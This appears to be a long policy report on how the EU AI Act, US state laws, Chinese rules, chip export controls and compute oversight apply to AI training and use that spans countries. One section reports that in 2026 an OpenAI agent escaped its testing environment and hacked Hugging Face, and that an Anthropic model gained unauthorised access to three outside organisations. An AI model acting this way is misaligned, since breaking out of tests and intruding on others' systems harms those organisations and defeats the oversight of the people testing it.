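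Malaysia has a lot of money at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The cause was therefore the smuggling investigations and the expectation of new controls. Companies have also asked for help with the licensing requirements, as The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports.

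BIS has a small staff for its share of the work. In 2025 one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The agency must now also handle licence applications for shipments to five more countries and review existing rentals by February. It also has to judge whether tenants are who they claim to be, which it can't do by counting the chips in a data centre.

BIS also has to interpret a rule it didn't draft. It announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This may only reflect the dispute between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over Megaspeed. But companies will take their questions about linked data centres and recommender systems to BIS, whose officials may not know what the drafters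 intended.

China's reaction could matter more than any of this. BIS released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping during what ABC News called a "fragile truce" on trade. The United States had already suspended its controls on Chinese subsidiaries after China limited exports of rare earths. Because BIS decides licences case by case, the administration could make a similar concession by approving more applications, without repealing the rule.

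No licence or penalty under section 744.24 had become public by early December 2026. The most visible action was the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November, under separate powers. A week later, Ismail (2026) reported in *Larangan AS berhubung tujuh syarikat dipercayai sementara* that the ban on the seven companies was thought to be temporary.

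## Do frontier model laws apply wherever a model was trained?

The American chip rule of November 2026 does not stop a company from taking its weights home and selling the model wherever it likes. Frontier model laws, which cover what happens next, require the developers of the most powerful models to assess dangers such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control, document their safety measures and report serious incidents.

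A developer that sells its model in Europe can't avoid the European law by training in Malaysia. The training location matters more when the developer keeps the model to itself or sells only what the model produces.

### What triggers each law

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare the European and American regimes as they stood in January 2026. Adding China's rules gives this picture:

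| Regime | Training | Hosting | Sale or release | Output | Internal use | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes, if an AI system's output is used in the EU | Probably, if the use is in the EU | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest model duties |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes, for public reports | No | Yes, for large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP; revenue over $500 million for large developers |
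| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if partly in New York | Possibly, if the model operates in New York | Yes, in New York | No | Yes, for large developers | Same as California |
| China's generative AI measures | No | No | Yes, to the public in mainland China | No | No | None |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only a duty to hand over material on request | 10²⁶ FLOP |

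Hosting is the easiest stage for a company to move, but whether these laws apply hardly depends on where a model is hosted. Only New York's wording might cover a model just because it runs on servers in the state.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its definitions don't depend on where the training happens. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, therefore can't avoid its requirements by renting chips in Texas or Norway. A developer in Beijing could meet the same definition. But California's courts presume that state laws don't cover conduct entirely outside the state, so the law would probably apply only if the developer did something in California, such as offer the model to people there.

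The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". This limit may exclude fewer models than it seems to, because a model that New Yorkers can use through an app is probably deployed there. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, an Illinois law also lists development as a trigger, but the main disclosure duties in these state laws still depend on deployment.

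China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company that only develops a model or uses it in-house, or a Chinese company that trains in Malaysia and serves only Indonesians. But once a company serves the Chinese public, it has to show that its training data came from lawful sources, wherever it trained the model. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can tell Chinese network operators to block it.

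Congress hadn't passed a frontier model law by early December 2026. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing a model above the threshold until they complied with a federal evaluation programme. A newer bill from Senators Schatz and Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

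### How the compute thresholds work

The American thresholds are ten times the European one. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below all of them. INF Tech's rented chips in Indonesia could train a model past the European threshold in 90 days. Of the reported rentals, only ByteDance's could clearly train one past the American thresholds as well.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because many businesses use it, and can change the threshold without new legislation. These powers are useful because computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and a small model trained on a large one's answers can be nearly as capable.

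### How the EU AI Act covers foreign companies

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained core, such as GPT-4, while a system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Under Article 2, the Act applies to:

- companies anywhere that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, or place a system on the market or put it into service there;
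- companies in the EU that use AI systems in their work;
- companies outside the EU that supply or use AI systems, if the output is used in the EU.

Under the EU AI Act, placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not users pay. This includes offering access over the internet and publishing weights that Europeans can download. It doesn't matter where the developer trains or hosts the model. The Act's duty to have a policy on EU copyright also applies to models trained abroad, at least according to recital 106.

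According to Recital 22 in the Act's preamble, the output rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running a system abroad and sending only the results to Europe. But the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which is narrower than Article 2. A company whose results reach Europe by accident could use this difference to argue that the Act doesn't apply to it.

Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the developer breaks the Act, the representative must resign and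 tell the AI Office why.

This gives regulators more than a GDPR representative does, because part of the audit file is in Europe before anyone asks for it.

### Has the EU used its powers against foreign developers?

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). These powers apply wherever the developer has its headquarters, and developers can be fined for refusing to answer its requests for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

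The AI Office has used its power to demand information from companies outside the EU. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, the Vienna firm that DeepSeek named as its GDPR representative. Heーthinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects foreign developers to have appointed a representative under the AI Act too. Huxiu counts more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

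In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

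The AI Office had not publicly fined a developer or restricted a model by then. OpenAI and Anthropic also have large European businesses to protect, so their answers are weak evidence of what a developer without such a business would do. If that developer had published its model's weights, a recall would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

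### When a model escapes before its release

Both companies' models broke into other organisations' systems while still in testing, which the AI Act generally excludes. The drafters hadn't settled whether the Act covers a model that does this during testing.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act plainly doesn't cover testing and that its drafters never foresaw models escaping. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who accepts that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing but says it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of the Hugging Face incident, which affected customers in the EU.

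On this reading, a model tested in California could come under the Act because it did damage in Europe. That would be sensible policy, since the people harmed have no other connection to the developer. But Article 2 refers to markets, use and output, not to damage. The Act's testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the drafters probably had deliberate trials in mind, and MLex (2026) finds it unclear how the provision applies to an escape.

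The Commission has a better argument if the developer later sells the model in the EU. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A company that wants to release a model in Europe would have to manage the risks of training it, even if the training happens in another country. This argument doesn't cover a model that the company never releases. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing.

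### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also use a finished model in its own business without selling it, which Kwon and Casper call internal deployment. AI companies use their models to write code, analyse experiments and help design the next model, often with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use and with access to the company's own systems. No customer or outside researcher sees the results, so regulators depend on what the company tells them.

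Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers much internal use of models, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use. Article 2 mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market, but recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper expect the recital to apply to most internal models, because most need software and tools around them to be useful.

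This route has two weaknesses. First, Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. A model that designs its successor might count as essential to a future product, but a developer could dispute that. Second, the Act defines "putting into service" as use in the EU. An American company whose staff use a model only in San Francisco doesn't meet that definition, although it might if engineers in Dublin used it too.

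California and New York require large developers to give the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks of using their models internally, and to review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". The summaries don't have to include the underlying test results, and the states have no independent way to check the summaries.

| | California | New York |
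|---|---|---|
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, and renew every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff who work on serious risks | None in the act |

Even a law with strong powers can fail if the regulator doesn't know that a developer has a covered model. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights from any covered developer, but a company that used its model only internally might give the department no reason to suspect it had one. The bill's ban on releasing a model without complying wouldn't affect that company either.

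Internal models also change more often than products. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company decides whether any single change was big enough to report.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties instead on how a system is used, such as whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Another option is to make a company comply once it uses more than a set amount of computing power to run a model. A regulator could verify this threshold more easily, but it might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also accept that more reporting could expose trade secrets and burden ordinary research.

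A company with a split pipeline could therefore use its most capable model only in a country without such laws and sell a weaker one in Europe. European regulators might then have no information about the stronger model, even with a full file on the weaker one.

### Which kinds of avoision depend on location

Yew and colleagues use "avoision" to mean conduct that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose, and they sort avoision of the AI Act into three tiers. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, fit into one of its exemptions, or accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with lighter duties. Each has precedents elsewhere. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make similar crops that didn't legally count as modified. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

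| Tier | Conduct | Does it depend on location? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Running AI abroad and sending Europe only a person's decision, or another program's result, based on its output | Yes |
| Scope | Placing servers or training outside the EU | Yes |
| Scope | Adding human approval or ordinary software so that a product no longer seems to be an "AI system" | No |
| Exemptions | Presenting commercial work as research, or releasing a model as open source while withholding what makes it useful | No |
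| Categories | Presenting a high-risk product as a general-purpose model | No |
| Categories | Keeping a model's benchmark scores or its countable training compute below the level for systemic risk | Only if the company spreads training over machines in several places |
| Categories | Arranging contracts or changes to a model so that another company bears the provider's duties | No |

Most kinds of avoidance in the catalogue would work just as well for a company with its whole pipeline in Paris. The kinds that depend on location are all in the scope tier. Success there benefits a company most, because a company outside the Act's scope has no duties under it.

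Moving servers seems the least promising of these options. Yew and colleagues reason that the Act applies to companies using AI only if they are established in the EU, so such companies may move their computing abroad. But a company in Paris is still established there even if its servers are in Morocco, and Article 2 covers foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU. Yew and colleagues themselves cite a case in which Google made a similar argument, that an Illinois law on biometric data didn't apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, pointing out that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

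They propose that EU lawmakers amend the Act or use technical standards to state explicitly that human and software intermediaries don't take a system outside it. For the exemptions, standards could define what a company must publish to qualify as open source. For the categories, they recommend independent risk assessments, suitable benchmarks and a standard way of counting FLOP when training is spread over many machines. These proposals would settle whether the Act applies but not how to enforce it, because none would give a European regulator access to an office abroad.

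### A model in Singapore and a job in Frankfurt

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a general-purpose language model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and never offers it to anyone. A bank in Frankfurt sends the company 5,000 job applications. The company runs the model on its own servers and emails back a ranking, which the bank uses to choose whom to interview.

Ranking job applicants is a "high-risk" use under the AI Act, which imposes duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act almost certainly covers the company's system, because its output is used in the EU, and recital 22 describes nearly the same arrangement. But the high-risk rules now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Until then, rejected applicants would depend mainly on the GDPR and employment law.

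The case becomes harder if the company's staff in Singapore read the ranking and write their own report recommending 50 candidates. The company could argue that the bank is using a person's judgement, not an AI system's output. It could add that a broad reading would cover any report sent to Europe by a foreign consultant who had used a chatbot, and that companies need to know in advance which law applies to them.

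The bank's applicants can reasonably answer that the output rule would achieve very little if one employee's signature were enough to avoid the Act. People also tend to follow a machine's advice, so the ranking may have decided the outcome even though a person wrote the report. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in a December 2023 GDPR case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

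A workable test might be whether the staff had the time and information to reach a different result from the system's. Under that test, a list of fifty names copied from the top of the ranking would be the system's output, but a report based on interviews with the candidates might not be. No court has yet decided this question under the AI Act.

The model is above the threshold for systemic risk, but the output rule applies to systems, and the duties on models apply only if a company places its model on the EU market. A regulator could cite recital 97 to argue that the company did this by building the model into a system that serves a European client. The company would reply that the system was only ever in service in Singapore. If the company is right, the EU could regulate how the model ranks applicants but not whether it can help with a cyberattack.

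German authorities could inspect the bank in either case, but they would have little power over the company in Singapore beyond telling the bank to stop using it.

### When another company modifies the model

In a split pipeline, one developer often trains a model and another adapts it. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, point out that most countries have no leading developers but many companies that use or adapt foreign models. These countries can enforce their rules against local companies, but rarely against a developer abroad.

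Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. A hospital supplier in Milan that adapted R1 to diagnose patients could become the provider of a high-risk system, even though DeepSeek trained the model.

The rule for general-purpose models is less clear. Recital 109 limits the duties of a company that fine-tunes a model to the changes it made, which could mean that even slight fine-tuning makes the company a provider. In December 2024, Hacker and colleagues preferred to apply the duties only when the changes significantly alter the model's risks, for example by removing its safety training. Every company that fine-tunes a model would still have to test whether its changes had that effect, which could be expensive for small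 firms.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the FLOP that went into the original model. For V3, a third is about 10²⁴ FLOP. A company with 64 H100 chips running at 40% utilisation would need about 15 months to use that much, so most companies that fine-tune such a model will never become its provider. The rule is easy to apply, but removing a model's safety training can take so little computation that it falls below the threshold.

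California's SB 53 counts computation differently, adding what was used for fine-tuning to what was used for the original training. This prevents a developer from staying under the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by dividing one large training run into several smaller ones. But it leaves some doubt about whether the law covers a company that slightly modifies someone else's model when that model is already above the threshold.

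The Commission's guidelines also cover models whose developers have clearly excluded the EU from their distribution and use. A company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. Tencent, for example, has released Hunyuan models under a licence that excludes the EU. A company in Milan that sold a product based on one would have to supply the technical documentation and the summary of training data itself, and would also be liable for breaching the licence.

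This gives the AI Office a company it can inspect and fine. But the company in Milan took no part in the training, and the Act would not require Tencent to give that company the records.

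## Could oversight of computing power, or joint action by regulators, cover the whole pipeline?

A regulator who can't get training records from a developer abroad could instead ask whoever owns the chips. Developers rent much of their computing power, so the owner is often a separate company with records of its own.

### Why computing power attracts regulators

The leading models train on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that few companies can afford to build. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues give several reasons for regulating AI through this hardware. Large data centres are easy to detect. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips or cut off a customer's access to them. The number of chips and the hours they ran can be used to estimate how much computation went into a model. A few companies dominate the supply chain. Data and model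 weights have none of these properties once someone has copied them.

This kind of oversight covers training and inference hosting, two of the four pipeline stages. A regulator would learn almost nothing from it about data collection. It also misses small models, because Heim and colleagues limit their plan to frontier models. The face-recognition company in the earlier example could train its model on a few dozen chips, so the plan wouldn't help the people the company photographed in country A.

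### What a cloud provider could do

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to help AI regulators roughly as banks help stop money laundering. A provider would protect customers' model weights from theft and keep records of who used how much computing power. It would also check customers' identities and activities, and refuse service to those who broke the rules.

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before a training run above a certain size. A developer rents 20,000 chips from a cloud provider without notifying the government, and says it will train several small models. The provider can check this claim against how heavily the chips are used and how much data they exchange, since both differ between one large training run and many small jobs. If the measurements don't match the claim, the provider can ask for an explanation, report the customer or stop the job.

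A provider can't find out everything a regulator might want to know. This was the position in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues:

| Question | Can the provider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, if it checks its largest customers thoroughly |
| Is the customer training a large model or running one? | Probably, from data that providers already collect |
| How much computation did the job use? | Yes, approximately |
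| Which data went into the model? | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |
| Did the developer run a particular safety test? | Not without seeing the customer's code or data |

"Confidential computing" might eventually help with the last two. With this technique, the chip would issue a signed statement about one aspect of a job, such as which dataset the customer used, and keep the rest secret. Nvidia's H100 has hardware for this, but developers hadn't yet proved the technique in commercial use.

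Some providers would have a conflict of interest. Google trains models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. A provider that profits from a training run has a reason not to report it. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, a register of chip sales, licences for providers and a whistleblower scheme.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required American companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 44,000 B200 chips, so even the 36,000 that ByteDance arranged to use in Malaysia would have been below the reporting threshold. The first binding rule to restrict large-scale renting of computing power, section 744.24 of the American export regulations, is meant to hold back China and applies regardless of whether a customer trains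 safely.

### Customers who go elsewhere

Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, customers and providers may move to places with less oversight. Customers can do this without relocating staff, as the Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia have shown. Some governments might advertise light rules to attract data centres, as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals.

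Heim and colleagues propose a club of countries that share oversight standards. The United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that supervised their own cloud providers. This would work only as long as the club kept its lead in chipmaking, and they accept that the plan could hurt the American chip industry.

Privacy law is another obstacle. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and requiring American cloud providers to report European customers to Washington could lead to a similar legal dispute. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report customers from allied countries to their own governments, which would then exchange some of the information with the US government.

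### When several providers each see part of a run

A developer could divide a training run among cloud providers so that each part is too small to report, just as money launderers sometimes split a large bank deposit. A provider can fairly easily see when its own data centres are working together. Separate providers would have to share information about their customers to detect this, which raises problems of confidentiality and competition law.

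Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold offers some protection. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above what today's models need, a developer would have to divide the next generation's training among more than ten providers to keep each share below it, but few providers in the world have enough chips.

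This argument depends on where the threshold is. As of early 2024, the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was higher than any publicly known training run. A developer who wanted three times that amount would need only four providers. The resulting model would be less advanced than the latest ones but still well above the threshold.

Distance used to be a greater obstacle to splitting up a training run, because the chips had to exchange results constantly. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that groups of chips could each train a copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining the results. In their tests, this cut communication by a factor of 500. In a 2025 follow-up on models of up to 10 billion weights, the loss of quality from this method shrank as the models grew.

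Large companies now link their own sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 1,100 kilometres apart, to work on the same training runs. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that year that a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread over sites thousands of kilometres apart without greatly increasing its cost or duration. It still expected developers to prefer very large single sites as long as they could get enough power.

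Training over the ordinary internet is much further behind. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training a model with 10 billion weights, using chips on three continents from about 30 contributors. The run used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that such projects used about a thousand times less computation than frontier models, but that their computation was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the frontier. At those rates they would catch up in about five years, but they would need enough people willing to contribute very large numbers of chips.

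For now, a frontier run split across several countries would be easy to notice at each site. If a developer divided 100,000 B200s equally among ten data centres, each data centre would have 30 times the capacity at which section 744.24 requires a licence for a Chinese customer. Each provider would know that it had a very large customer, but not that the customer was also renting from nine others.

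### Checking where a chip is

A government that allows chips to go to Malaysia may also want to know that they stay there. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Eight members of the US House, from both parties, introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. As TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* explains, the chip communicates with a server over a secure channel, and the server measures how long the data takes to travel. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between chip and server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within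 1,000 kilometres, which rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion can delay a signal from a nearby chip. Fist, one of the researchers behind the cloud proposal, told reporters that the method could identify the country a chip is in.

The bill would allow inspections of data centres or statements from the companies themselves instead of this method, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose the method and have a year to impose it.

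Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for by moving incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal training, but the practical point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. But "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could still require them.

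The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has designed chips, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

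The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s. It also points out that the industry wants the technology proven in worldwide use before any law requires it, but that worldwide use may not happen without such a law.

Nvidia itself has since weakened the industry's case. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that American officials could use the tool for audits.

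The bill came close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its defence spending. Neither chamber had passed the combined bill by 4 December.

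Location checks would help to catch diversion, which investigators suspect in the Megaspeed case, but they wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The chips that ByteDance arranged to use through Aolani could pass every check in Malaysia while a team in Beijing trained models on them. Detecting that would require information about how the chips are used. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early draft of the bill put off such measures until after a feasibility study. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, has language that deals directly with Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

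### Keeping inference inside one country

A developer can also move computation from training to inference. A model often gives better answers if it works through a problem at length, or tries it many times and keeps the best result. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training but might need only 10²⁴ if the model does much more work per answer. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is below every threshold in the European and American frontier laws.

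Rules on inference could fill this gap. One option is jurisdiction-bounded inference, in which a provider runs a model only on servers in a specified country. Large cloud providers already offer a basic version through region settings, which let a German hospital, for example, tell its regulator that patients' questions go only to servers in Frankfurt.

The provider's logs can support that claim about location, but they don't show where the developer trained the model, whether the training was lawful, or what the answers are used for. A model confined to servers in Germany can still answer a user in Kenya unless the provider also restricts who may use it.

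Regulators also have to trust the provider. *Beyond Training* examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. None is adequate against a company backed by a capable state, because the company could falsify its reports about which model it is running. The paper's ratings also assume a large commercial provider, but a company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines in Milan has no provider to keep logs.

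Customer checks would also be harder. Few of a cloud provider's customers rent thousands of chips for months, but an inference service may get millions of short requests, many of them from other programs. Checking what each request is for would mean reading people's conversations.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The regulator in country B, where the face-recognition company has its head office, could inspect nearly everything but may have no reason to do so. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to create an incentive. An international organisation would set minimum standards for AI and certify the countries whose regulators enforce them. Certified countries would then refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

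If B lost its certification, D would have to block the company's service even if the servers were in a certified country. B would lose export business by failing to regulate, and a company would gain little by moving there. Trager and colleagues would also let certification depend on whether a country had written these trade restrictions into its law. Governments wouldn't then have to agree on a punishment each time, because the restrictions would apply unless a government changed its law.

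The standards could require each country to license frontier training runs, the firms behind them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to report customers who train frontier models, which would help regulators recognise a run split among providers. A small country could ask the organisation to do the technical monitoring, but its own courts would impose any penalties.

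Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' regulators meet them. The FAA downgraded Mexico's regulator in May 2021, and Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until September 2023, however safe each airline was. Shipping relies more on inspections in port. European countries rank the countries where ships are registered by how often inspectors have detained their ships, and inspect ships from badly ranked countries more often.

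The comparison is weaker for AI. An aircraft has a visible registration, but customs officers can't tell by looking at a product sold in D whether it contains weights from B, and the seller may have fine-tuned those weights since. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to develop further.

Agreeing on the standards would also be difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the jurisdictions it studied address the same four functions but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen describe the models or the content they produce. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger. An organisation that asked countries to license training runs above a set number of FLOP would therefore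 be asking most of these jurisdictions to adopt a kind of rule they don't have.

Countries could take the more modest step of recognising each other's certificates for individual AI systems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that accreditation networks for this exist in other fields but still have to be extended to AI. A company in B could then have its system tested once and sell it in D without a second audit. This would save honest companies money, but on its own it wouldn't affect a company that never applied for a certificate.

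### Would the pacing proposals bind training abroad?

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one.

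Congress could apply these duties to American companies wherever they train. A court in California could punish Anthropic for a forbidden training run in Norway, just as the FTC can make an American company delete a model from a server in Ireland. But the law would have little power over a Chinese developer that trained in Malaysia and sold to Indonesians. The US government could threaten to cut off the developer's chips or keep it out of the American market, but neither would guarantee a pause.

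On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. A company that signed could apply the limits to its training in any country, but the agreement wouldn't bind companies that didn't sign.

They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. An evaluator with access to the finished weights could measure it without knowing where the developer's chips were. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

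In an open letter in July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Because the effort would be international, the proposal went further towards covering training abroad, but governments would still have to agree to use the tools.

### What regulators have done together

In July 2020 the British and Australian privacy regulators opened a joint investigation into Clearview under an agreement that let them share information. They gathered evidence together but decided separately, each under its own law. In November 2021 Australia's regulator announced that it had ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and delete the ones it had. The British regulator fined Clearview six months later.

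Cooperation saved the regulators from investigating the same scraping twice, but it gave neither any power in New York. In 2023 an Australian tribunal agreed that Clearview was subject to Australian law, and the company then dropped its appeal. In August 2024 the Australian regulator said it would take no further action, but it did not say that Clearview had complied.

European data protection authorities have worked together more regularly. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT in April 2023, when OpenAI had no lead regulator in the EU. The task force wrote a common questionnaire for OpenAI and published its preliminary views in May 2024. In February 2025, about two weeks after Italy's order against DeepSeek, the board expanded the task force's remit to cover AI enforcement in general.

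The task force can't itself fine a company or ban a service. Its members can exchange evidence and interpret the GDPR the same way, but their measures against DeepSeek ranged from Italy's ban to Greece's demand for an EU representative.

The international network of AI safety institutes deals with the models themselves. Government bodies from nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024. The countries included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In their first joint exercise, members tested an open-weight model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. This is useful groundwork for countries that want to rely on each other's tests. But the network can't compel developers to provide models, and in December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement and evaluation.

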